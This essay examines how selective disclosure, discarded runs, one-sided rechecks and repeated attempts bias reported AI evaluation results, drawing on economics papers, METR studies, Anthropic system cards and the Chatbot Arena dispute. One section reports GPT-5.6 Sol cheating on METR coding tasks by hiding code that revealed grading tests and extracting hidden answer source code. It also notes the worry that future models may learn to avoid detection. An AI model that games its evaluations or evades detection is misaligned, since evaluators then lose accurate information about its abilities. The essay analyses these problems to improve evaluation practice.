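Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as a profit forecast, whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One reason he gave is that some managers have no information and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one of them.

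In the version that Smith teaches, companies with scores above some threshold T publish and the rest stay silent. A company exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so T must also be the score that readers assign to a silent company:

**T = [pm + (1 − p)FL] / [p + (1 − p)F]**

Here p is the chance that a company has no result, m is the average score of all companies, F is the share of scores below T, and L is the average of those low scores. The formula is an average over the silent companies, some of which have no result and some of which are hiding a low score.

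With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, T depends only on p.

| Chance that a company has no result | Companies hide scores below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 20% | 31 |
| 1% | 9 |
| 0% | 0 |

When one company in five has no result, a company that scored 10 can stay silent and readers will treat it as if it had scored 31. More than half of the silent companies are hiding a score, but readers can't tell which ones. This also hurts the companies that never ran the test, because readers would otherwise assume they were average.

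AI testing fits these conditions well because outsiders often don't know which tests a company ran. Before OpenAI admitted that its launch process had no test for sycophancy, outsiders couldn't tell from its silence whether it had run no test or had run one and disliked the result. The table also suggests a partial remedy, which is a law requiring every developer to run a particular test. If the public knows that nearly all developers comply, a developer's silence about its result becomes much stronger evidence of a bad result, even if the law doesn't require publication.

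A company may also choose its tests knowing that it can hide the results. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) studies a sender who designs a test that sometimes produces no evidence, and who can hide a result by pretending that this happened. If the test fails to produce evidence often enough, the sender chooses one that gives only a pass or a fail. Readers then learn whether the product passed, but not by how much.

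Smith cites research on company forecasts which found that managers publish some bad news that these models predict they would hide. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for keeping quiet. Both motives could also affect AI companies, though a lawsuit is a threat only if somebody is likely to learn what the company knew.

### How people respond in experiments

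In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling in a simple laboratory game, in which one participant had private information and could disclose it to another or withhold it. Participants disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the recipient to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback. Readers of safety reports seldom get that feedback, because they rarely find out what a silent company knew. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

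A newer experiment, reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), compares staying silent with showing selected evidence. It recruited 414 students in New York. In each round, a "sender" saw whether an urn was red or yellow and looked at some balls drawn from it, marked A to D. A ball from the red urn had a 45% chance of being an A, compared with 10% for the yellow urn. The sender could show some of the balls to a "receiver", who then estimated how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Senders could show at most one ball or at most three, and they saw either that same number of balls, 10 or 50. Receivers knew both the limit and how many balls the sender had seen.

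When senders could show every ball they had, they withheld about a third of them. When they had 10 or 50 to choose from, they showed nearly as many as the rules allowed and mostly picked the best. Receivers adjusted for this selection, but not enough. On seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average if it was the only ball drawn, and at 64% if the sender had chosen it from 50. With 50 balls, their estimates were still 10 to 12 percentage points too high on average, about twice the error when senders could show everything.

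A rule that forced senders to show three balls would do little in the versions with 50 balls, because most senders already showed their best three. Similarly, a company could comply with a law requiring six test results by publishing six passes. Farina and colleagues suggest requiring particular items instead, or a larger number of items, and note that either change can have unwanted effects.

Readers can still learn from selected evidence. When senders could show three balls, an ideal reader could learn more from the best three of ten than from three drawn at random. A sender with a yellow urn has only a 7% chance of finding three As among ten balls, so he usually has to show something worse, which reveals his urn. With 50 balls his chance is 89%, and his report looks much like an honest sender's. Readers therefore learn most from a published example when the company had few others to choose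 from.

Some senders gave up money to avoid misleading anyone. In the version with three balls from 50, the researchers classed 17% of senders as "deception-averse". These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, but often showed bad ones when it was yellow. They averaged 51 points a round, while senders who always picked the best balls averaged 65. The participants were students playing for about $30 each, so we can't infer from the experiment how many of a company's communications staff would do the same with their jobs at stake.

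### When private testing helps

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows that letting outsiders watch every test can backfire as a remedy for selective reporting, because a company that must reveal everything may choose to test less. In the paper's model, a regulator decides whether a product stays on the market, and a company can test it for free until a deadline. Both want to withdraw an unsafe product and keep a safe one, but the regulator must be surer than the company that the product is safe before keeping it on the market.

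An invented example shows the main result. Of 100 models on the market, 75 are safe and 25 are unsafe, but nobody knows which. A single test would prove 45 of the safe models safe and 5 of the unsafe ones unsafe. It would be inconclusive for the other 50, of which 30 are safe. The regulator keeps a model on the market if it is at least 70% likely to be safe, so it would allow an untested model (75%) but withdraw one with an inconclusive result (60%).

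| Company would keep a model that is at least | If testing is open | If testing is private |
|---|---|---|
| 30% likely to be safe | No tests, and all 25 unsafe models stay | 5 unsafe models go and 20 stay |
| 58% likely to be safe | All 25 unsafe models go, with 30 safe ones | 5 unsafe models go and 20 stay |

The company with the 30% standard won't test in the open, because it would lose a model it wants to keep if the result were inconclusive. It runs the test in private, reports the five models proved unsafe, and says nothing about the rest. The regulator can infer from this silence that the company hasn't found proof that the remaining models are unsafe, and allows them. Both the company and the regulator are better off than with no test. The company with the 58% standard cares enough about removing unsafe models to test in the open, so private testing only lets it hide inconclusive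 results that the regulator would have acted on.

Herresthal concludes that hidden testing can help both the company and the regulator when their standards are far apart and the regulator already leans towards keeping the product. It hurts the regulator when their standards are closer but they would still disagree about what the company finds. In her main model, hidden testing never helps a regulator who starts out wanting to withdraw the product, because the company then has nothing to lose by testing openly. It also makes no difference if the company doesn't care whether the product is safe.

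For the first kind of company, the regulator would do best if it sometimes saw the test results. In the example, the company will still run the test as long as the chance that the regulator sees the results is no more than 10%.

Herresthal applies this to public registries of drug trials, which might discourage a company with low standards from running studies after a drug goes on sale. The result is theoretical and doesn't show which AI companies resemble the first row of the table. It also assumes that the regulator can't require the test. A regulator who could require both the test and publication of its results would get the best outcome in the table from either company. The case for making test results public is therefore stronger where the law also requires the tests.

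### All communication selects

Farina and colleagues quote Walter Lippmann's 1922 remark that every newspaper is "the result of a whole series of selections". The same is true of every system card, and Davis accepts that reporting everything is impossible. Objecting to selection itself would therefore mean objecting to every report. A more useful standard is that selection is honest if the author discloses the rule, or if knowing the rule would not change the reader's conclusion.

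The first half of this standard rests on Davis's observation that a reader who knows the selection rule can correct for it, so he says that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind". A reader told "We ran ten tests and list the passes" can work out the odds of 22 to 1. If the report says "We list some of the tests our model passed", that is also true, but she has to guess how many tests were run.

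She also needs to know when the company chose the rule. A company that saw four failures come in on 2 June could then adopt the neutral-sounding rule "We report every test completed by 1 June." *Preregistration* would prevent this by having the company record, before it knows the results, which tests it will run and how it will judge them. Some selection happens earlier, while staff are producing the evidence. For example, a team might double-check only the results it dislikes, which a rule about what to publish wouldn't reveal.

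Announcing a selection rule can be awkward for a company. A commenter on Davis's post noted that saying "I don't talk about X" is riskiest just as X becomes controversial, and suggested wording the rule broadly enough to cover future topics. If an AI company's cyberattack tests began to show alarming results, and it announced that same month that it would no longer publish them, readers would guess why. The company could avoid this by setting the rule years ahead.

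Disclosing the rule may not be enough for real readers. The receivers in the urn experiment knew how many balls the sender had to choose from and were still too trusting. A company that wants readers to reach the right conclusion should disclose the rule and add one line reporting the four failures. A company that openly publishes only good news is honest about its rule, but its readers still don't know whether the model is safe.

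The second half of the standard permits omissions that make no difference. A company that publishes 50 transcripts picked at random from 1,000 has left out 95% of them without favouring either side. But the company usually judges what would make a difference, and its readers have different questions from its own. Leaving out one failure in 1,000 runs hardly changes the pass rate, but a regulator would want to know if the model had switched off the software monitoring it in that run.

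Omissions that look harmless one at a time can also add up. Suppose a model passes 20 tests and fails six, with the same probabilities as before. The 20 passes alone favour "safe" by about 3,300 to 1. Adding any one failure would still leave odds of about 830 to 1, so a manager who considers each failure separately could decide that none of the six is worth mentioning. But all 26 results together slightly favour "unsafe".

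## How dropouts, discarded runs and follow-up questions change a result

In the 26-test example, the manager chose among results that already existed. A result can also change while a study is under way, when participants leave or when researchers throw out runs that look invalid or ask certain people to reconsider their answers. Researchers often have good reasons for these decisions, but a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell how much any of this changed it, or in which direction.

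### Firms that fail and tools that people give up

Managers learn a lot from watching other organisations, but they can watch only the ones that survived. Books and the business press narrow the sample further by concentrating on successes. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) showed that this shortage of failures can make a risky practice look profitable even if it does not improve performance on average.

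Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn a return of 5%. Another 100 firms invest heavily in a new technology, and 50 of them earn 25% while the other 50 lose 15%, so their average is also 5%. The losing firms then close. A researcher who studies only the surviving firms finds that those that invested in the technology earned 25% and the cautious ones 5%, and concludes that the investment adds 20 percentage points to returns.

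Adding the failed firms to a comparison may not be enough to correct it. As Denrell told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), people tend to call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly, although much of the difference comes from events that managers don't control. Anyone comparing companies' AI projects faces the same problem with hindsight, and may also miss the failures, since a company that abandoned its project has less reason to publish a case study about it.

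Denrell and James March described a related problem in 2001 and called it the *hot stove effect*. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones as well. Someone whose first try goes badly stops trying, so she never collects the evidence that could change her mind. If the first try goes unusually well, she carries on, and later results correct her opinion. Opinions that are too low therefore tend to last longer than opinions that are too high.

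Suppose an AI coding tool helps with 60% of tasks, and 100 engineers each try it once. It doesn't help 40 of them, and they stop using it. The other 60 keep using it until they have each done ten tasks, including the first. It helps them with an average of 6.4 of the ten tasks, slightly more than its true rate, because they all began with a success.

| Source | How often the tool seems to help |
|---|---|
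| The 60 engineers who still use it | 64% |
| All 100 engineers, with equal weight for each | 38% |
| A log of all 640 tasks | 60% |

The log gives the right answer because the engineers who gave up contribute only one task each, but only if they recorded that one bad experience before they stopped.

### Developers who won't work without AI

Dropouts can also hide a benefit, as METR found when it tried to measure how AI affects programmers. In its first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 2% to 39%.

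METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. Developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They then recorded how long each task took. Across more than 800 tasks, AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included the possibility that AI made no difference or slowed people down.

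METR does not trust these figures. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of the participants who answered a survey, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably deterred more people.

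Random assignment doesn't solve the problem of developers withholding tasks, because METR could assign only the tasks they submitted. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours without AI. AI would cut six of them to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each, reducing her total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If she submits only the first six, the experiment will find a saving of 10%, however fairly METR assigns them.

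Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that METR had assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Because this happened after the random assignment, it could distort the comparison even for the tasks that developers submitted. If they abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the ones they finish without it will be unusually quick, and AI will look less useful. METR judged this problem less severe than the refusals and the withheld tasks.

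All of this makes AI look worse than it is only if developers can tell roughly which tasks it will speed up. METR's first study found that developers' estimates of their own speedup could be quite unreliable. If their guesses about individual tasks were no better than chance, holding tasks back would shrink the sample without biasing the result. METR thinks the guesses are accurate enough to bias it, and treats its estimates as a likely lower bound on the true effect. METR believes AI speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

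METR studies productivity partly to learn how much AI could accelerate AI research, so an estimate that is too low could lead it to underestimate a risk. It published the estimates anyway, along with the data and its reasons for doubting the estimates. Without those reasons, a reader who saw the 4% figure might well have concluded that AI made little difference.

METR could leave less room for picking tasks by having each developer work entirely with AI or entirely without it, but even more people might refuse to join. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more of them to comply. A survey doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In May, METR (2026) described one that asked people how much AI tools had increased the value of their work, and how much money they would accept to go without the tools. Such a survey can include AI's keenest users, but it relies on their estimates of what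 they would have achieved without it.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Researchers sometimes have to decide what to do with a run that breaks the rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can keep working.

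According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR used the pattern of successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. An estimate of several days is therefore an extrapolation beyond the longest tasks.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested using the same basic software. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it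 scored these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

For example, a model might attempt a task 20 times, solving it honestly four times, failing honestly six times and cheating ten times. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating runs count as failures, 40% if the researchers discard them and 70% if they count as successes. The model completes the task more than half the time only under the last rule.

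Discarding the ten runs assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in the rest. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, it would have failed most of the ten anyway, and 40% is too high. If it takes any shortcut it finds, even on tasks it could solve, counting all ten as failures gives 20%, which is too low. Discarding runs also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper end of its interval is more than five years of full-time work.

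Removing the shortcut and rerunning the task is one way to find out what the model could have done without cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports both this approach and the simpler one of marking such answers wrong, on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. When Anthropic improved its search for cheating, it found three more unintended solutions in the best single-agent result and marked them wrong. In a version with several agents working together, it found 11, blocked the leaked answers and reran the problems. The agents still solved eight of them. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 percentage points, while the reruns lowered it by only 0.24. Results on 11 web-search problems can't settle how GPT-5.6 Sol would do on long coding tasks, but they show that a model may cheat on problems it can solve.

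If METR had published only its usual estimate, readers would have seen a model roughly on a par with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. A company advertising the model could have published only "over 270 hours" and truthfully said that it counted every run in which the model passed the tests. With all three estimates, readers can see that the choice of rule changes the result more than twentyfold, and they can choose the rule that suits their question. A customer who needs code that does what she asked has good reason to count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means should take the higher figures more seriously.

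METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores from OpenAI. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on METR catching the cheating, because any cheat it missed would count as a success and could make them too high.

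The cheating is itself a finding, and a company that silently discarded the runs would lose it. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's misbehaviour, but said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

A study can lose an unwelcome answer even when nobody drops out and the researchers discard nothing. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic would have had to make a documented case that it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out this ability, so Anthropic based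 its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

Anthropic (2026) describes the survey in the model's system card. The question was whether the model would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely with those improvements, and two thought the model could already do it.

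Anthropic then contacted the five whose answers implied higher capability, but not the other 11. It had reason to query some of them, because several had given inconsistent answers. Some, for example, thought the model could replace a researcher but was unlikely to manage a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card summarised the result as "0 of 16".

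A careful reader of the system card could find the original answers and learn about the follow-up. But the Anthropic risk report published that month said only that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It referred readers to the system card for more on the model's abilities but didn't mention that five people had first answered differently. The report called the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low" because of the model's limited abilities.

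### METR's objections

METR reviewed this part of the risk report with access to unpublished material, on terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question during the follow-up. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be a good reason to set the original answer aside, but, as METR put it, Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

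METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also criticises the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 45% chance of the model reaching the threshold would tick the same box as someone who saw almost no chance. Even if all 16 had chosen it from the start, their answers would not have shown that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people enter any percentage.

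The wording may also have pushed people towards low answers. At the start of the survey, staff read that it was one of Anthropic's main inputs for "ruling out or in" the next level of safeguards. The label on the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff who did expect to see them had to contradict a survey from their own colleagues.

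METR thought staff might also feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. It said it had no reason to expect that the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone in this case, though it saw only summaries of them. It rated the follow-ups, the wording and the small sample as minor issues, and the coarse answer options and the miscounted response as significant ones.

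METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. If it had relied only on the evidence in the risk report, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic was also less confident in its system card than the summary suggests. It called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage as a precaution.

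Five initial positive answers out of 16 would have been awkward for Anthropic to publish, but they might not have changed its decision. Although the company had set no pass mark in advance, it expected a model at the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all of its research areas.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the count in the risk report, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. Anthropic has since published a new risk report, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, dates to August, but it is unclear whether the company corrected the count in the old one.

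### Why fair rechecks can give an unfair total

Checking only unwelcome answers can bias the total even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose a company asks 100 staff whether a model has crossed a threshold. After careful thought, 50 would say yes and 50 no. But they answer in a hurry, and one in five mistakenly gives the opposite answer.

| View after careful thought | First answer "yes" | First answer "no" |
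|---|---|---|
| Yes (50 people) | 40 | 10 |
| No (50 people) | 10 | 40 |

At first, 50 people say yes. This total is correct because ten people said yes by mistake and ten said no by mistake. The company then rechecks only the 50 who said yes, fairly helping each person work out what they really think. Ten change their answer to no, and the total falls to 40. Every recheck was correct, but the total is now wrong because the company didn't recheck the ten people who said no by mistake. If it had rechecked only the people who said no, the total would have risen to 60.

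Rechecking only one side's answers is sometimes better than leaving them alone. If only ten of the 100 people really thought the model had crossed the threshold, the same error rate would produce 26 yes answers, 18 of them mistakes. Rechecking those 26 would reduce the total to eight, much closer to the truth. When few people hold a view, a large share of those who seem to hold it may have misread the question, which is a fair argument for querying surprising answers. But this kind of recheck can only lower the total, so it can't show that the first count was too low.

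A finding of "none" is especially vulnerable to this problem because a single changed answer would make it false. If each of the 11 people at Anthropic who first said "unlikely" had a 10% chance of changing their mind after a similar conversation, there would be a 69% chance that at least one would. The true chance may well have been lower, because one of the misunderstandings Anthropic found among the five would not have mattered among the 11. Someone who doubts that a model can meet an easier threshold would also doubt that it can meet a harder one. But someone who had imagined too hard a threshold could have changed their answer to yes. Most or all of the five answers had changed on a second look, which gave Anthropic a good reason to check the other 11 too.

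One-sided checks can also lower results that a company would like to be high. Anthropic's improved search for cheating on BrowseComp looked for correct answers that the model had reached improperly, not for good answers wrongly marked as incorrect, so it could only lower the scores. Anthropic rechecked only the best of the single-agent results. The effect was tiny, but on a test with more marking errors, the same practice could make the best set-up look worse than one that nobody had checked.

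With only 16 people, Anthropic could have questioned everyone again, or decided before seeing the answers which inconsistencies would lead to a follow-up. It could also have reported the count before and after the follow-ups.

In a larger survey, a company can recheck a random sample of the answers it likes. Suppose 100 staff say yes and 900 say no, which is the answer the company prefers. The company rechecks all 100 yes answers, and 40 people stand by them. It also rechecks a random 90 of the no answers, and nine people change to yes, which suggests that about 90 of the full 900 would. The best estimate of the total number of yes answers is then about 130. If the company had rechecked only the yes answers, it would have reported 40.

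## Repeated attempts: publishing the best variant and retesting until a model passes

Like rechecking only unwelcome results, repeated attempts make a favorable result more likely. Developers can test many variants of a model and publish only the best score, or alter a model that has failed a safety test and retest it until it passes. Both can be sensible ways to build a better model, and the published result is true either way. But the best of 27 scores, or a pass after nine failures, is weaker evidence than the same result from a single attempt, and readers seldom know how many attempts there were.

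### Why the best score is usually too high

A test score is partly luck, because a test includes only some of the possible questions. If a model would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, its score on a 500-question test will typically miss 70% by about two percentage points, which is the score's *standard deviation*. A developer that tests one variant is as likely to have bad luck as good, but one that tests many and picks the highest scorer tends to pick a variant whose score was raised by luck.

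In this table every variant's true score is 70%, so anything above that is luck.

| Variants tested | Expected best score if luck is independent | If each pair has a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| 27 | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 71.6% |

With 27 independent variants, the winner's expected excess is about two standard deviations. But variants of one model tend to get the same questions right, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores together, and a developer gains nothing by choosing among variants that share the same luck. The general formula is

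**excess = m × σ × √(1 − ρ)**

σ is the standard deviation of one score, and ρ is the correlation between each pair. The multiplier m is the expected maximum of as many independent draws as there are variants, measured in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. At a correlation of 0.9, the luck a variant doesn't share with the others is about a third as large as its total luck, so the excess for 27 variants falls to about 0.6 standard deviations.

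The right value of ρ depends on how a leaderboard weights its tests and on what is treated as the source of luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, compared five variants of a small open model on 14,042 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 school maths problems. Across all the questions, the correlation was 0.90. When the two tests had equal weight, the correlation of the combined scores was only 0.46, because most of the luck then came from the shorter test, where the variants differed more. At that value, the best of 27 variants would score about 1.5 standard deviations above its true quality. The correlation rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated the choice of subjects in the knowledge test, rather than the individual questions, as the source of luck. They use such figures to work out how many hidden variants a published lead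 could withstand.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-known dispute about private variants concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Users type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores that account for each opponent's strength. A model that scores 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

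*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers tested several unreleased variants at once under code names, without having to publish the scores. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and academic labs had none. According to the paper's conference version, the model that emerged from the 27 variants took second place.

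The losing scores were private, so Singh and colleagues could not measure what Meta had gained. Instead, they ran an experiment with models from Cohere, which employed eight of the 13 researchers. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them.

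LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. That is correct, and the gap between the copies' scores was almost certainly noise. But a developer that can choose which score to publish would still pass four competitors, without improving its model, by publishing 1069 and dropping 1052.

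The size of the advantage is less certain. The paper's summary of its simulation gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The intervals in the Cohere experiment imply a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the best of 27 equally good, independent variants would gain about 20 points. A gain of 10 to 20 points from luck looks plausible, which could move a model up several places but is far less than 100 points.

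Variants also differ in quality, and LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find the best one. Suppose 27 variants differ in real quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck changes their scores by the same standard deviation. The winner would score about 28 points above the average variant, with about 14 points from quality and 14 from luck. The developer would be right to release it, but the published score would be about 14 points too high.

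Even if Arena's voters really do prefer a model, other users may not. Meta tested a version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard that it had customised to appeal to human preferences, and released a different version to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were secret. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which it dates to March 2024, allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously. In its reply, LMArena promised to state "explicitly" that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear. It denied favouring large companies and said that they submit more models because they develop more. It had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than xAI or OpenAI. Both sides had a stake in the dispute,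 since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and LMArena depends on people trusting it.

### What the leaderboard changed

LMArena (2025), since renamed Arena, revised its policy in September to state that developers could test multiple variants. If a model's votes date from before its release, Arena now marks its score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. The label appeared on the leaderboard on 18 September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. By April 2026, Arena required a developer that launched a model early on the site to confirm in writing that it would release the same model it had tested (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ.

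Fresh votes help correct a score inflated by luck, because they are no more likely to overrate the released model than to underrate it. But the correction is slow if Arena adds them to the old votes. If the first 3,000 votes put a model 11 points too high, another 3,000 would still leave it about 5 points too high on average. A score based only on fresh votes would not carry over the earlier error.

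Singh and colleagues had asked for two stronger rules, which would require Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, contains neither. Developers still get their variants' results privately and can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, although nobody can stop the test of a public one. Arena defends the practice by saying that companies would otherwise compare variants internally, and that its users get to try them early. Early access does benefit users, but readers of the leaderboard still can't tell whether a model beat two other variants or 40.

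Most benchmarks use a fixed set of tasks and can't collect fresh votes. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied how luck affects the leading model's score on 14 of these benchmarks. They repeatedly split each benchmark's tasks in half, using one half to pick the leader and the other to score it again. The leader's first score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points, and their statistical correction reduced this error to 0.73 points.

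Two models tied for first of 173 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, with scores of 79.2%. Xu and colleagues' correction for selection among the leaderboard entries lowered both scores to 78.3%. The benchmark's top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. The correction does not account for variants that developers tested in private, so the scores could be inflated by more than 0.9 points.

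### Retesting a model that failed

Safety tests often give a pass or a fail instead of a score. A developer whose model fails can then alter it, test it again, and get a pass by luck. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe. An unsafe model passes the test with probability 0.1, and a safe one with probability 0.95. After each failure, the developer makes a change that doesn't fix the fault but gives the model a new, independent chance of passing.

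| Attempts allowed | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Unsafe share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 27 | 900 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 65 | 900 | 6.7% |
| No limit | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A model that passes when allowed up to ten attempts is more than five times as likely to be unsafe as one that passes when allowed only one. If the number of attempts is unlimited, every model eventually passes, so the developer learns nothing from the test.

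The averages in the table hide how much a model's chance of being unsafe depends on the number of attempts it needed to pass. A model that passed on its first attempt has a 1.2% chance of being unsafe. The chance is 17% if it failed once before passing, and 79% if it failed twice, because safe models rarely fail twice. Readers can't distinguish these three cases if the system card reports only the pass.

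The example probably exaggerates the effect of luck. A model that fails for a stable reason will tend to keep failing, so its attempts are not independent. But if a change happens to remove the behaviour the test detects without fixing the underlying fault, the model will tend to keep passing.

### Repairing the fault or only the result

A developer can fairly reply that the purpose of testing is to find and fix failures. When a part fails a stress test, an aircraft maker should fix it rather than scrap the design or release it unchanged. Whether a retest is reassuring depends on what the change to the model did. In the next table, each failed model in the example gets one change and one more attempt.

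| Effect of the change on unsafe models that failed | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Unsafe share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 19 | 898 | 2.1% |
| Cures 80% of them | 12 | 966 | 1.2% |
| Makes them pass as often as safe ones, without curing any | 96 | 898 | 9.6% |

With a good repair, the developer can release 978 models instead of 865, at the same 1.2% risk as before. If the change affects only the test result, 993 models pass and the risk is eight times as high. Nearly every model passes in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from the pass rate which kind of change it made.

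Researchers have debated this problem for *misalignment*, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, Matt MacDermott compares two ways to use a test for misalignment. In his example, a developer has a list of training ideas, each with a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. The developer's test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

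A developer can train against an alignment test by penalising the model during training whenever it fails. MacDermott thinks a model that passes would probably still have only a 10% chance of being aligned, because in his example a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. The developer can instead validate against the test, by keeping it out of training and running it at the end. If the model fails, the developer discards it and trains another from a new idea. Of 100 models trained this way, nine of the ten aligned ones would pass and so would nine of the 90 misaligned ones, so a passing model would have a 50% chance of being aligned.

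That figure stays at 50% even if the developer needs 20 attempts, because MacDermott's developer discards each failure and starts again with a new 10% chance of success. The retesting example has a different result because the developer keeps the faulty model, so each attempt is another chance for the test to miss the same fault.

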